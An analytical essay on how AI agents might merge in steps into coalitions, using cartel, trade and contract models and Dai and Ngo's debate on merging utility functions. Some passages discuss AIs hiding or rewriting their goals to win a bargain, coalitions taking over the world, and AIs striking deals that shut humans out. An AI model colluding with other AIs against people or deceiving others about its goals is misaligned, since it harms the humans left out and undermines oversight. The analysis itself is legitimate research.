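# Sequential coalition formation among many AI agents and who it exploits

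## How more than two agents can merge in steps

In sequential coalition formation, agents combine into larger groups a few at a time, so some are already united when the others come to bargain. Economists have studied it in cartels, lobbies, customs unions and political parties. Writers on artificial intelligence also discuss it, because AI agents may one day be able to merge their goals along with their resources, which firms and countries do only roughly.

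Two or more agents merge when they combine their resources and goals into one agent, or build a joint successor that pursues a compromise of their goals. A coalition is a group of agents that has merged or agreed to act as one. The full merger is the coalition of all the agents, which game theorists call the grand coalition. An outsider is an agent not in the coalition under discussion, and a late joiner is one that joins after some of the others have merged.

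Game theory gives four conflicting answers to the question of who loses when agents merge in steps. In one group of models, late joiners lose because the agents that merged first can set the terms. In a second, the agents that merge early bear the costs of cooperation, and those that stay out do best. In a third, the winning coalition turns on its own members once it no longer needs them. In a fourth, nobody loses, because bargaining continues until every agent has joined the merger.

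### What it would mean for AI agents to merge

The idea that AIs might merge has circulated since at least 2009. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, discussed its consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He thinks AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. Two AIs with functions U1 and U2 could both verifiably adopt a compromise, such as the weighted average w·U1 + (1 − w)·U2. Or they could build a successor with that function and give it everything they own.

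If another compromise would give both AIs more, they would switch to it. With some technical exceptions, the compromises that remain are the ones that maximise a weighted sum, so the AIs only have to bargain over the weight w.

Scott Alexander, a blogger, gave a vivid version of the idea, which the forum LessWrong quotes in its entry *Values handshakes*. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. Both can work out that the first would win a war with probability 60%. So they skip the war and merge into a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Compared with dividing the universe by treaty, this lets them use each resource for whatever it suits best, and it gives them a united front against any third party. The shares come from what each AI could expect if it refused to merge. (The example hides one wrinkle. If each AI simply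 wants as many of its own objects as possible, and both kinds cost the same to make, an agent that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will make only paperclips. To get a real compromise the two need diminishing returns, or a weighted coin toss that decides which goal the successor adopts.)

A promise to change one's own goals does little good if the other side cannot check it. To solve this, Dai proposes a procedure that he credits to Tim Freeman. He named it "secure joint construction" in the comments under *Freaky Fairness*, a post about games between programs that can read each other's source code. One AI proposes a decision algorithm for a successor AI, and the two exchange counter-proposals until they agree. They then build the successor together, each monitoring the work to make sure it runs the agreed algorithm. Finally, both transfer all their resources to it and shut down,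 which leaves no deal that either could break.

Another participant in that thread asked for something simple enough to program, and Dai sketched a toy version. Each player sends a string to a construction service. The service builds one machine for each distinct string, with the string as its program, and every player may then sign its resources over to that machine. Suppose they then play a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit a program that cooperates when every player has signed over its resources and defects otherwise, neither gains by keeping its resources.

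Engineers can already do a small part of this with real hardware. The research organisation FAR.AI's page for the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes security features in current processors and some AI chips that can prove that nobody has tampered with the running code and that the chip has loaded the expected model. Relying on this proof means trusting the company that designed and made the chip. The proof also covers less than a merger needs, because someone can know exactly which model is running without knowing what it will try to achieve.

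Richard Ngo, an independent researcher on theories of agency who previously worked at OpenAI, has argued against Dai that secure joint construction helps only if the source code contains an explicit utility function that the builders can extract and average with another. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other party may inspect every number in it without learning what to put into the compromise. He adds that an agent has a reason to cheat even if its goals are explicit. It can claim to care enormously about some prize and then, if a better bargaining position is worth it, rewrite itself before the inspection so that the claim becomes true.

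Dai had answers to most of this. AIs might isolate the part of a network that encodes its goals and optimise a weighted average of two such parts. They might work out each other's original goals from records of training. Even without utility functions, they could negotiate a successor whose values both accept. Ngo doubts that inferring goals will be easy among equals, since AIs would get better at hiding goals as they got better at finding them. The disagreement is about how readable the goals of advanced AIs will be, and neither argument settles that.

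Ngo concludes that the bottleneck is legible goals, more than utility functions as such. A company that aims only at shareholder value can absorb another company fairly easily. Royal marriages could unite Spain because the interests of two royal houses stood in for the much messier interests of their countries. If this carries over to AIs, agents whose goals others can read will merge early, and the rest, perhaps including humans, will join late or be left out. Dai worries that agents will simplify their own goals too soon to get into a winning coalition. He also thinks an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could not merge with one that does not, so human design choices matter too.

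### Why the order matters with three or more agents

Two agents can merge only with each other. When there are three, any two can merge without the third, and the threat of being left out affects every proposal.

*Freaky Fairness* ran into this problem. It proposes a program for games with money payoffs in which every player can read every other player's program. The program cooperates with exact copies of itself and divides the winnings by the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. If any players run something else, the copies work together to hold down those players' winnings. The paper claims that no group of players could gain by switching to a different program.

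A reader with the username benelliott published a counterexample in *Freaky unfairness* (2011). Three players each nominate one player, and anybody with at least two nominations wins $300. The Shapley value gives each of them $100. If one player deviates, the other two nominate one of themselves and share the prize, so the deviator gets nothing. But if two players deviate together, they get $150 each, and the third cannot stop them. No other way of sharing the prize would prevent this, because a split that is safe from every pair would have to give each pair at least $300. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the three shares would have to total at least $450, which is more than the prize. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core, the core being the set of splits that no group can improve on by acting alone.

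The author accepted this correction to *Freaky Fairness*. For AI mergers, this means that complete knowledge of one another's code does not remove the problem. It lets agents trust the deals they make, but it doesn't determine who deals with whom, and two agents that trust each other completely can more easily shut out the third.

### The vocabulary of coalition games

In the same discussion, Dai said that his first thoughts about merging had been an attempt to reinvent parts of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve when their members can make binding agreements. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013), a survey for the Handbook of Game Theory, sets out the concepts the field uses.

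A characteristic function lists what each coalition can earn, assuming its earnings do not depend on how the other agents group themselves. In the nomination game, a single player can earn $0, a coalition of any two can earn $300, and a coalition of all three can earn $300. A partition function does not need this assumption because it lists what each coalition earns under every possible grouping of all the agents. It is therefore longer, since three agents can group themselves in five ways, four agents in fifteen and five agents in fifty-two.

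The longer table is needed when mergers have externalities, meaning they change the payoffs of outsiders. The externality is positive when two of three rival firms merge and raise their price, because the third can then sell at a higher price too. It is negative when two armed groups merge and become strong enough to plunder a third that neither could have beaten alone.

An outside option is what an agent gets if it refuses the deal on offer. In Alexander's story, this is the gamble of a war at 60-40 odds. A binding agreement is one that no party can break or reopen alone. Much of the literature also treats such agreements as irreversible, so a coalition, once formed, can neither break up nor join a larger one. Other models let the members sign a new agreement if all of them consent. Step-by-step mergers need agreements that can be changed this way, because otherwise the first pair to form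 could never take in the agent it left out. Ray and Vohra assume that somebody can enforce agreements and leave aside how. Secure joint construction is meant to give AIs that ability.

The bargaining protocol sets who may propose, to whom, who answers, and what follows a refusal. It can change the result a good deal, as Ray and Vohra show with a game that has the same structure as the nomination game (any two of three players can secure the whole prize). Each round of delay multiplies the prize by a factor δ just below 1.

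Under one rule, whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. If a proposer can keep a share x, a player who refuses can get x one round later, which is worth δx now, so the proposer must offer δx. The two shares add up to 1, so x = 1/(1 + δ), which is close to one half. Under another rule, a random draw picks the next proposer from all three players after every refusal. By symmetry, each player can expect a third of the prize from a new round, so refusing is worth only δ/3. The proposer offers that much and keeps a little more than two thirds. The winning pair therefore divides the $300 about 150-150 under the first rule and about 200-100 under the second, and the third player gets nothing either way.

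These calculations look for a stationary perfect equilibrium. "Perfect" means that every strategy is a best reply at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. "Stationary" means that strategies depend only on who has merged and what is on offer, not on how players behaved in earlier rounds. Perfection alone determines the payoffs when there are two bargainers, but not when there are three or more, because players can then sustain many divisions of the prize by rewarding and punishing one another for past behaviour. Theorists add stationarity largely because it gives definite predictions. It is much less clear whether it describes AI agents with complete records of earlier talks, so results that depend on it deserve some suspicion.

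### A running example

Take three equal agents, A, B and C. Alone, each earns 10. If all three merge, they earn V = 48 together. A and B may merge first, in which case the pair earns P and C, the outsider, earns o. The partition function is then:

| Grouping | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| A, B and C all separate | 10, 10, 10 |
| A and B merged, C separate | P for the pair, o for C |
| Full merger | 48 in total |

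The externality of the first merger is o − 10. A characteristic function cannot represent externalities, so using one would require o to be 10.

If all three bargain at once, the full merger earns 18 more than the 30 they earn separately. Equal agents divide that gain equally, so each gets 6 more and ends with 16, which this report calls the simultaneous share. This matches a result in Ray and Vohra that bargainers in stationary equilibrium divide a sum equally if they lose almost nothing by delay and an agent that refuses an offer has some chance of making the next one.

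An agent is weakly exploited if it gets less than its simultaneous share, here 16, and strongly exploited if it gets less than it had before any merger, here 10. An agent that ends with 13 has gained from the mergers but is still weakly exploited, because it would have gotten 16 in a single round of bargaining.

Now let A and B merge first and then bargain with C as one party. If the talks fail, the pair keeps P and C keeps o, which makes P + o in total. If they succeed, there is V to divide, so the gain from agreement is V − P − o. Each party needs at least what it already has, and they split the gain equally. The late joiner C therefore gets

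o + (V − P − o)/2 = (V + o − P)/2.

The pair's share of V is P + (V − P − o)/2 = (V + P − o)/2, and if A and B split this evenly, each gets (V + P − o)/4. C's share falls by half a unit for each extra unit the pair can earn without C, and rises by half a unit for each extra unit C can earn without the pair.

The equal split between two parties has some theoretical support. In the two-party bargaining game that Ray and Vohra analyse, the party that receives the first offer gets a fraction δμ/(1 − δ(1 − 2μ)) of the gain, where δ is the discount factor and μ is the chance that a party that refuses an offer makes the next one. With μ = 0.1, the fraction is about 32% at δ = 0.9 and about 48% at δ = 0.99. For any μ above zero, it approaches one half as δ approaches 1.

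The formula also assumes that payoffs can be divided and transferred between agents, that all three agents know V, P and o, and that V is at least P + o and does not depend on the order of the mergers. The pair must bargain as one party, and C must be unable to lure B away from A. Finally, the pair and C must keep earning P and o for as long as the talks last. If a party could instead collect its outside option only by leaving the talks permanently, patient bargainers who take turns making offers would split the 48 equally, 24 each, unless one of them could get more than 24 by leaving. With P = 30 and o = 10, the pair would then take 30 and C would get 18, compared with 14 for C under the formula.

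One might also object to treating the pair as a single bargainer, since it contains two of the three original agents. If it takes two thirds of the gain, C gets

o + (V − P − o)/3 = (V + 2o − P)/3.

The threshold for weak exploitation moves as well. Under the equal split C falls below 16 when P − o is more than 16. When the pair takes two thirds, C falls below 16 as soon as P is more than 2o, in other words when a member of the pair earns more on average than the outsider does in the meantime. Some values of P and o, picked only for illustration, give these final payoffs:

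| P | o | C, equal split | A and B each, equal split | C, pair takes two thirds | A and B each, pair takes two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 14.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| 30 | 4 | 11 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| 24 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 18.7 | 14.7 |

With P = 20 and o = 10, the first merger earns nothing extra, and under the equal split A and B lose by merging because they now count as one agent instead of two. With P = 30 and o = 10, they gain at C's expense. With P = 24 and o = 16, C does better than they do under either rule.

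Strong exploitation through a voluntary deal also requires the first merger to push o below 10, because C can always refuse and keep o. Even then, C may not end below 10. With P = 30 and o = 4, it ends on 11 under the equal split and on 8.7 when the pair takes two thirds of the gain.

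## The view that late joiners are exploited

A late joiner can do badly because the first merger changes what happens if it refuses to join. Before any merger, an agent that turns down a deal keeps what it already had. Once two others have merged, the same agent may face a stronger rival or have fewer partners to trade with. The early members can then get it to join, without deceiving anyone, by offering terms that are better than its new position, even if they are worse than its old one.

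### Two first mergers that harm the outsider

In the running example, C gets (V + o − P)/2 when it joins the merged pair, where V is 48, P is what the pair earns until then, and o is what C earns until then.

Suppose A and B merge and earn P = 28, up from 20, while C's earnings fall from 10 to o = 4. The pair and C now earn 32 in total, and a full merger would earn 48. They split the gain of 16 equally, so C gets 4 + 8 = 12 and the pair gets 28 + 8 = 36, or 18 for each member. C ends up with more than the 10 it began with but less than the 16 it would get if all three merged at once, so it is weakly exploited.

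Now suppose the pair earns P = 34 and C still falls to 4. A full merger adds only 10, so C gets 4 + 5 = 9, and A and B get 19.5 each. This is strong exploitation, because C had 10 before anyone merged. C joins anyway because it would get only 4 if it refused.

The full merger earns 48 in both cases, so A and B together gain what C loses compared with its simultaneous share, which is 4 in the first case and 7 in the second. C ends with less than the 10 it began with whenever P − o is more than 28. If the pair instead counts as two bargainers and takes two thirds of the gain, C ends with 9.3 when P = 28 and 7.3 when P = 34, so it is worse off than it began in both cases.

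The first merger may even lose money. With P = 18 and o = 0, A and B earn 2 less than they did separately, but C now earns nothing on its own, so it settles for 15 when it joins. A and B then get 16.5 each, slightly more than the 16 they would have got by bargaining with C from the start. Two agents can therefore profit from a merger that creates no value if it hurts the third enough.

If the three agents agreed beforehand to bargain only as a group, each would get 16 as long as all three kept the agreement. But when P = 28, any two of them can get 18 each by breaking it and merging first. If a random draw decided which pair merged first, every agent would still get 16 on average, since 18 + 18 + 12 = 48, but the one left out would bear all the harm. An agent that expects to be left out therefore has the most reason to want a binding promise, and the other two have the least reason to give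 one.

### Signing agents up in turn

With more agents, the party that starts the process can use each new member to weaken those who remain. Genicot and Ray's *Contracts and Externalities* (2003 working paper, published in the Journal of Economic Theory in 2006) studies a principal that offers contracts to several agents. An agent's outside option improves with the number of agents that have not yet signed, so each signature makes refusal less attractive to the others. In merger terms, the principal and the agents it has signed are the coalition.

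Genicot and Ray explicitly rule out coordination failure as the reason the agents sign. In such a failure, agents accept a bad offer only because each fears that the others will accept, although they would all do better by refusing together.

In one version of the model, the principal can approach each agent only once, and there is a single equilibrium with two phases. The principal first makes good offers to a group of agents at once, though not all on the same terms. It then approaches the rest one at a time, and its offers drop sharply to near the lowest of all the outside options.

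A small case, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why the terms collapse. The principal faces four agents and earns 10 from each one it signs, before paying that agent. An agent that is still free at the end gets an amount that depends on how many are free:

| Agents free at the end | Payoff of each free agent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 |

Each agent receives one offer, accepts if it is indifferent, and loses nothing from delay. The principal pays the four agents 16, 14, 2 and 2.

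Suppose two agents have signed and two have not. If the third agent refuses, the principal turns to the fourth, who can hold out for 9 because refusing would leave two agents free. The principal still makes 1 by paying 9, so it signs the fourth agent, leaving the third as the only free agent, with 2. The third agent foresees this and accepts 2. The fourth would then be the only free agent if it refused, so it also accepts 2.

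When only one agent has signed, the second can refuse and stay free for good, which raises the payments the other two can demand. The third could then demand 14 and the fourth 9, a total of 23 for two agents worth 20. The principal would give up, leaving three agents free and the second with 14, so the second accepts nothing less than 14. By the same reasoning, the first agent can demand 16, because if it refused, the other three would cost 16 + 14 + 9 = 39 and bring in only 30.

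The principal loses 6 on the first agent and 4 on the second, then makes 8 on each of the last two, for a profit of 6. Before it arrived, the four agents had 64 between them. They now have 34, and the total, including the principal's profit, has fallen to 40. The principal has to pay the early agents well because they could have stopped the whole process by refusing, which the third and fourth agents can no longer do.

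(The case leaves out time. When talks take time, an agent that refuses earns more for a while, until the others have signed, which is one reason for offers to sit slightly above the lowest outside option.)

Genicot and Ray also let the principal return to agents that have refused. Many equilibria are then possible, and in some of them the agents delay signing, but they must sign eventually. The longest possible delay grows without limit as the agents become more patient, but more patient agents also put more weight on the periods after they sign. Suppose an agent gets 16 per period while everyone is free and 2 per period after signing. If it discounts each period by a factor of 0.99 and holds out for 100 periods, its discounted average is about 10.9. With a factor of 0.999 and 1,000 periods, the average is about the same. Genicot and Ray prove that the average stays below the fully free payoff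 by a margin that does not vanish as patience grows.

Genicot (2006) summarises the result in *Research Statement* as limited resistance. A few agents may get relatively high offers, or the agents may refuse for a while, but most eventually accept terms well below what they had when all were free.

### When a leader prefers to bargain in sequence

In the running example, A and B happen to merge first, but in trade talks a powerful country can often choose whether to negotiate with everyone together or with one partner at a time. In *Negotiating free trade*, Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007) worked out when it will choose each. They think the United States has played this leading role since the Second World War. In their model, the leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to two follower countries, and countries can compensate one another with side payments.

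If the leader bargains with both followers at once, either can veto the agreement and leave all three countries separate. The leader therefore has to give each follower what it would get with no agreements. If the leader bargains in sequence, a refusal by the first follower also leaves all three separate, so the first follower gets the same as before. But if the second follower refuses, it faces a bloc of the other two. The leader only has to match what the second follower would get as the outsider.

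With the numbers of the running example (10 for each country alone, 48 for all three together, 4 for an outsider), the payoffs are:

| | Leader | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| In sequence | 34 | 10 | 4 |

The second follower loses 6 and the leader gains 6. The second follower is exploited in both senses, because it started with 10 and would also have received 10 if all the agents had bargained at once.

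Aghion and colleagues assume that a full agreement earns more than the countries could earn under any other grouping. They then prove that the leader strictly prefers to bargain with the followers one at a time if being left out of a merger would harm at least one of them, strictly prefers to bargain with both at once if it would help both, and is indifferent if it would affect neither. If the followers differ, the leader goes first to the one that would lose less, or gain more, from being left out. Suppose follower X would get 8 if left out and Y would get 4. The leader signs X first for 10, then Y for 4, and keeps 34. In the opposite order, it would have to give Y 10 and X 8, and would keep only 30.

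These payoffs do not depend on how much the leader and its first partner can earn by themselves, whereas under the equal split a stronger pair always worsens C's terms. When the leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, C already gets no more than its outside option, so only a fall in that option can hurt it further. Aghion and colleagues note that the leader gains from policies that cause such a fall. In their model, each unit of damage to the last follower's outside option is worth a whole unit to the leader, compared with half a unit under the equal split.

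Other research also suggests that an agent's place in the queue is no accident. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (Muenster and Reisinger, 2026) studies a principal that bargains with two agents of different bargaining strength, and finds that different orders usually lead to different agreements. It also finds that with negative externalities, the principal does better by dealing with the stronger agent first and leaving the weaker one until last, when the weaker agent has the least to bargain with. The principal can expect a large share from the weaker agent later, which gives it a good fallback in its talks with the stronger one.

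In their trade model, Aghion and colleagues assume that talks end if the first follower refuses. They also examined two variations. In one, the leader can turn to the second follower after a refusal, so a first follower that profits when the others merge can refuse and let them do it. In the other, the leader cannot commit to what the first follower will get. Either change can strengthen the followers so much that the leader no longer finds it worthwhile to bring in both.

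In the running example, the first change hurts the followers. If the first follower refuses, the leader can still sign the second for 10, earn 28 with it and keep 18, which is more than it gets alone. The first follower would be left outside with 4, so it accepts 4. The second follower then also accepts 4, and the leader keeps 40. The rule that a refusal ends the talks had protected the first follower, much as the first two agents in the Genicot and Ray case could protect themselves as long as their refusal stopped the principal.

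### Joining a deal that one never wanted

In the harsher of the two cases with o = 4, C would have voted against the whole process, because it had 10 when all three were separate and ends with 9. But by the time A and B make their offer, C can only choose between 9 and 4. Its acceptance shows that it prefers the merger to being left out, not that it prefers the merger to the original situation.

A and B can put C in this position only if they can go ahead without C and, by doing so, take away what C had before. Otherwise C could refuse and keep its 10, however much the pair gained.

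Genicot describes a similar problem in labour markets. Labourers in poor countries often enter bonded labour or serfdom voluntarily because they have no better alternative. In her model, landlords can strategically cut off labourers' other sources of credit, so that servitude becomes their best remaining choice. She argues that it is reasonable to call this exploitation even though the labourers agreed to it. She concludes that banning such arrangements could substantially improve labourers' lives by encouraging alternatives to develop.

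The same reasoning suggests that a remedy for mergers is to protect what the outsider had before. Suppose A and B together earn 34 but must pay C 6 to compensate for its loss while it stays out. That leaves them with 28 and C with 10. C then gets (48 + 10 − 28)/2 = 15 in the full merger, instead of 9. The full merger still earns 48, so compensation doesn't reduce the group's total, but A and B will resist it because their shares fall from 19.5 to 16.5 each.

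A principal has more power over agents when it can write more elaborate contracts. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses one principal dealing with many agents. When the principal publicly commits to a separate contract with each agent, the outcome can be inefficient because the contracts affect what agents get if they refuse. When it can make its dealings with each agent depend on messages from the others, the outcome is efficient, but this doesn't protect agents that refuse, because the principal threatens anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. AI agents that could read one another's code might find such contracts easier to write than firms do, since each could check that the program contained the punishment.

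### The pressure on agents to simplify their values

AI agents could have to change what they want in order to join a coalition early. Dai worries that they will therefore simplify their goals before they understand what those goals ought to be. If agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents have an incentive to adopt explicit utility functions too, whether to get into the coalition that takes over the world or only to defend themselves against it. Dai counts humans, and AIs that serve human values, among the agents under this pressure.

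Ngo added an example that doesn't involve AI goals. Suppose a small council ends up deciding how advanced AI develops. A dictatorship could easily join in return for a seat for its dictator. A democracy would find it harder, because its people might object to giving their current leader that much power. The country whose interests are easiest to specify joins first, but most of those interests are left out of the agreement.

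The running example can show how strong the pressure is. Take P = 34 and o = 4, so that an early member ends with 19.5 and the late joiner with 9. Suppose that any agent can simplify its values, at a cost equal to 3 units of what it originally cared about, and that agents with simple values merge first. Where there is a tie, a random draw decides. C's average payoff then depends on what A and B do:

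| How many of A and B simplify | C keeps its values | C simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16.5 |
| One | 14.25 | 16.5 |
| Both | 9 | 13 |

A, B and C each do better by simplifying their own values, whatever the others do. All three therefore simplify and average 13, although they would have averaged 16 if none had. None of them moves up the queue, and each has damaged its own values to keep its place.

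With P = 28, the gap between early and late is smaller, and the result changes. If neither of the others simplifies, C gets 16 by keeping its values and 15 by simplifying. If both simplify, C gets 12 by keeping its values and 13 by simplifying. It is therefore stable for everybody to simplify or for nobody to, depending on what the agents expect. An agreement not to simplify would be enough to prevent the race, whereas in the harsher case the agents would also need a way to enforce it.

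Ngo is more hopeful than Dai. Few existing agents would want much simpler goals, other things being equal, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in this way. He also thinks the universe is large enough to leave plenty of room for deals that benefit everyone. And he suggests that powerful agents might keep devoting some resources to their weaker predecessors' values, which would give each generation less reason to fight the next.

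Another participant agreed that simplification may be unnecessary, but for a different reason. An AI could adopt the goal of keeping humans alive and handing resources back to them later, a short instruction that points to human values without spelling them out. The loss from simplifying in the table would then fall from 3 to nearly 0, and the race would do little damage. The participant did not accept the argument from the size of the universe, because an agent whose values grow in proportion to the resources it controls always wants more, however much there is to share.

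Ngo's hope depends on the existing agents talking before anyone starts a race, since they can only agree to avoid one beforehand. Dai's worry seems stronger for agents that can change their goals quickly and privately, since the others may not find out until the first coalition has formed.

### Rivals that divide the spoils

A commenter under Dai's 2019 post disputed the idea that competition among AIs would protect humans by making the AIs check one another. He compared AIs with the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America between them more or less peacefully. He gave the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion in China as examples. He also imagined a Native American adviser giving his people the disastrous advice that the laws keeping peace among European nations would protect them too, as long as they registered as a nation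 and signed treaties.

The commenter expects something similar if there are several advanced AIs. The AIs may have different designs, goals and owners, and their users may have told them to compete. Even if they are fighting each other, they could still reach a deal that cuts out humans, just as European powers often cut out their local allies.

The analogy does show that agents can agree at the expense of outsiders without merging or trusting one another much, since a truce over one issue is enough. But it has a weakness as evidence that late joiners lose because they are late. The colonial powers had far more military strength than most of the peoples they conquered, so a single power acting alone might have defeated them. In the running example, C starts out as strong as A or B and loses only because of the order of the mergers. The analogy fits better if humans are already much weaker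 than the AIs, in which case an agreement among the AIs matters mainly because humans can no longer play them off against one another.

### If the outsider can bid for a partner

In both cases with o = 4, C watches A and B merge and does nothing until they make it an offer. The principal in Genicot and Ray's model also has no rival. A real outsider might try to stop the first coalition from forming.

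Suppose P = 28, and A and C compete to become B's partner. The winner and B will have 36 to split, and the loser will get 12 as the late joiner. A and C are therefore each willing to keep as little as 12 and offer B the other 24, so B gets 24 and they get 12 each. With P = 34, B gets 30 and the other two get 9 each. Competition lowers the early partner's payoff to the late joiner's level. B collects the whole gain, which puts it in a position similar to the leader's in the trade model.

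If C can also bid for A, no agreement is stable. When P = 28, C can tempt away any early member holding less than 24, so the pair would need 48 to be secure, and it has only 36. The nomination game is unstable for the same reason, since any two of its three players could take the prize. The late joiner still does badly, but the theory doesn't determine which agent that will be until someone specifies who makes offers to whom and when offers stop.

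If A and B can complete a binding merger before C knows that they are talking, C has no chance to bid. The assumption of an unopposed first merger is therefore more realistic if AIs can negotiate in secret and build a joint successor quickly than if they negotiate openly.

### If refusing does not get worse

All the cases of strong exploitation in this section depend on an outside option that falls as others join. In the Genicot and Ray case, if a free agent got 16 however many others had signed, the principal would not sign anybody, because each agent is worth only 10 to it. If a free agent always got 9, the principal would sign all four for 9 each. Nobody would lose by the contracts, and it would not matter who signed first.

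*Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) concludes that if agents' outside options do not depend on what other players do, all stationary perfect equilibria are efficient as long as the agents avoid coordination failures. This holds even if their interim actions affect one another. If outside options do depend on other players, it is possible that every such equilibrium is inefficient.

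An agent considering refusal also has to predict what the others will do next. Ray and Vohra give the example of a firm thinking about staying out of a cartel, which has to predict whether the remaining firms will form a smaller cartel or give up. In Genicot and Ray's model, the principal gives up if an early agent refuses but carries on if a late one does. The prediction that late joiners lose is therefore strongest where everyone expects the coalition to go ahead even if one agent refuses.

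Some evidence from trade supports the assumption that the outside option gets worse. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1997 review by Winters, who reported that most studies of European integration found what amounts to harm to outsiders. They also cite work by Chang and Winters, which found that Mercosur, the customs union of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, worsened the terms of trade of several non-members, including the United States and Japan, whose exporters had to accept lower prices in Brazil. These findings don't show that the outsiders later joined on bad terms, which is the second half of the argument.

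The assumption fails for environmental agreements. Aghion and colleagues point out that the externalities there are positive, because a country outside the agreement also enjoys the cleaner air. If each outsider in their model got 16 instead of 4, the leader would have to give its second follower 16, and would keep 22 by bargaining in sequence, compared with 28 by bargaining with both at once. The last country to join would get better terms than the first follower, so the leader would prefer to bargain with both at once.

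## The view that agents that stay out do best

Because outsiders also benefit from an environmental treaty, each country would like the others to sign first. The same can happen whenever a merger has a positive externality. The members bear the burden of cooperating, while an outsider benefits without contributing, and its outside option improves as more agents join. Early members can also lose even if the merger doesn't affect outsiders, because two agents that bargain as one may get a smaller total share than they would separately.

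### Nine firms merge and one stays out

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, analysed a game in which agents form coalitions one after another. The first agent in a fixed order proposes a coalition that includes itself, and it may stay out by proposing a coalition of one. The other agents named in the proposal answer in turn. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game. If one refuses, it must make the next proposal. Once a coalition has formed, the first remaining agent makes a proposal to the others that remain, and this continues until every agent belongs to a coalition.

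Once a coalition forms, it can neither grow nor split. A fixed rule divides what each coalition earns, so the agents don't bargain over money. Each agent therefore only has to work out which grouping of all the agents its choice will lead to.

Bloch applied the game to firms that make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. The firms choose their output simultaneously, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. Let M be the square of the margin between the highest price that any customer would pay and the unit cost. If K separate groups are left in the market, each group earns M/(K + 1)², however many firms it contains, and its members share this equally. With ten firms, the payoffs are:

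| Grouping | Each member of the merged group | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All ten separate | – | M/121 |
| All ten merged | M/40 | – |
| Nine merged, one outside | M/81 | M/9 |
| Eight merged, two outside | M/128 | M/16 |

The nine merged firms together earn what the outsider earns alone. They cut their joint output to what a single firm would produce, which raises the price, and the outsider sells at the higher price without cutting its own output.

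Suppose firm 1 moves first. If it proposes a merger of all ten, it gets M/40. If it announces that it will stay out and the other nine merge, it gets M/9, more than four times as much. The nine merge because each then earns M/81, compared with M/121 if they all stay separate.

Firm 2 would like to do the same. If it stayed out and the remaining eight merged, it would get M/16 instead of M/81. But those eight would earn only M/128 each by merging, slightly less than the M/121 they get if nobody merges, so they would stay separate. Firm 2 would then get M/121 too, so it does better to propose a merger of the nine. The others accept because none could do better by refusing and making its own proposal.

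The outsider earns nine times as much as each member. The members are weakly exploited, because an equal share of a full merger would give each of them M/40, about twice the M/81 they earn. They are not exploited in the strong sense, because M/81 is still about 1.5 times the M/121 they would earn without merging.

The number of outsiders grows slowly with the size of the industry. With twenty firms, Bloch's formula gives three outsiders and a cartel of seventeen, and each outsider earns seventeen times what a member does. The cartel must be large to be profitable. Bloch cites earlier work by Salant and colleagues, who found that a cartel in such a market needs to include at least four fifths of the firms.

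The result depends heavily on the assumption that size brings no advantage. Nine firms with constant unit costs are no more productive together than one, so they gain only a higher price by merging. Agents that merge to pool scarce resources would be in a stronger position than Bloch's cartel. The fixed order also matters because it decides which firm stays out. Bloch acknowledges that this asymmetry comes from outside the game and that the agents' ability to commit themselves drives the outcome.

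### When staying out is a credible threat

Firm 1 can profit from staying out but firm 2 cannot, because the remaining firms react differently to each. Ray and Vohra (1999) illustrate the point in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* with two examples in which three agents consider a full merger. One is a three-firm market like Bloch's. In the other, the agents provide a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it.

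| | Each agent in a full merger | An agent that leaves, if the other two stay together | Each of the other two, if they stay together | Each agent if all separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | M/12 | M/9 | M/18 | M/16 |
| Public good | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |

In both examples, an agent gains by leaving if the other two stay together. In the cartel, the other two would split up, because each would earn M/18 by staying together and M/16 by splitting. The firm that left would then also earn M/16, less than the M/12 it gave up, so a firm that foresees the split won't leave.

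In the public good example, if one agent leaves, the other two stay together for 0.25 each because they would get nothing if they split. The agent that leaves can therefore count on getting 2. All three can reason this way, but a full merger earns only 3, so it cannot give each of them 2. Ray and Vohra find it difficult to avoid an inefficient outcome in which one agent stays out and the three earn 2.5 between them instead of 3.

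Staying out is therefore a credible threat only if the remaining agents would rather merge without the holdout than give up. In the previous section, the same condition weakened late joiners because a coalition that formed without them reduced their outside option. Here, such a coalition raises the outside option of the agent that stays out, so an agent wants the others to be determined to merge.

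Ray and Vohra concede that their argument leaves out renegotiation. If the agents could reopen their agreement, the remaining two would try to lure the outsider back, because the three together would earn another 0.5. The outsider would have a strong bargaining position. If it and the pair split the gain equally, it would get 2.25 and the other two would get 0.375 each. But Ray and Vohra also ask what would protect the outsider's advantage after it rejoined, since another agent could then threaten to leave. They say these questions are hard to model, and in their own model a coalition cannot grow after it has formed.

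### How merging can weaken a bargaining position

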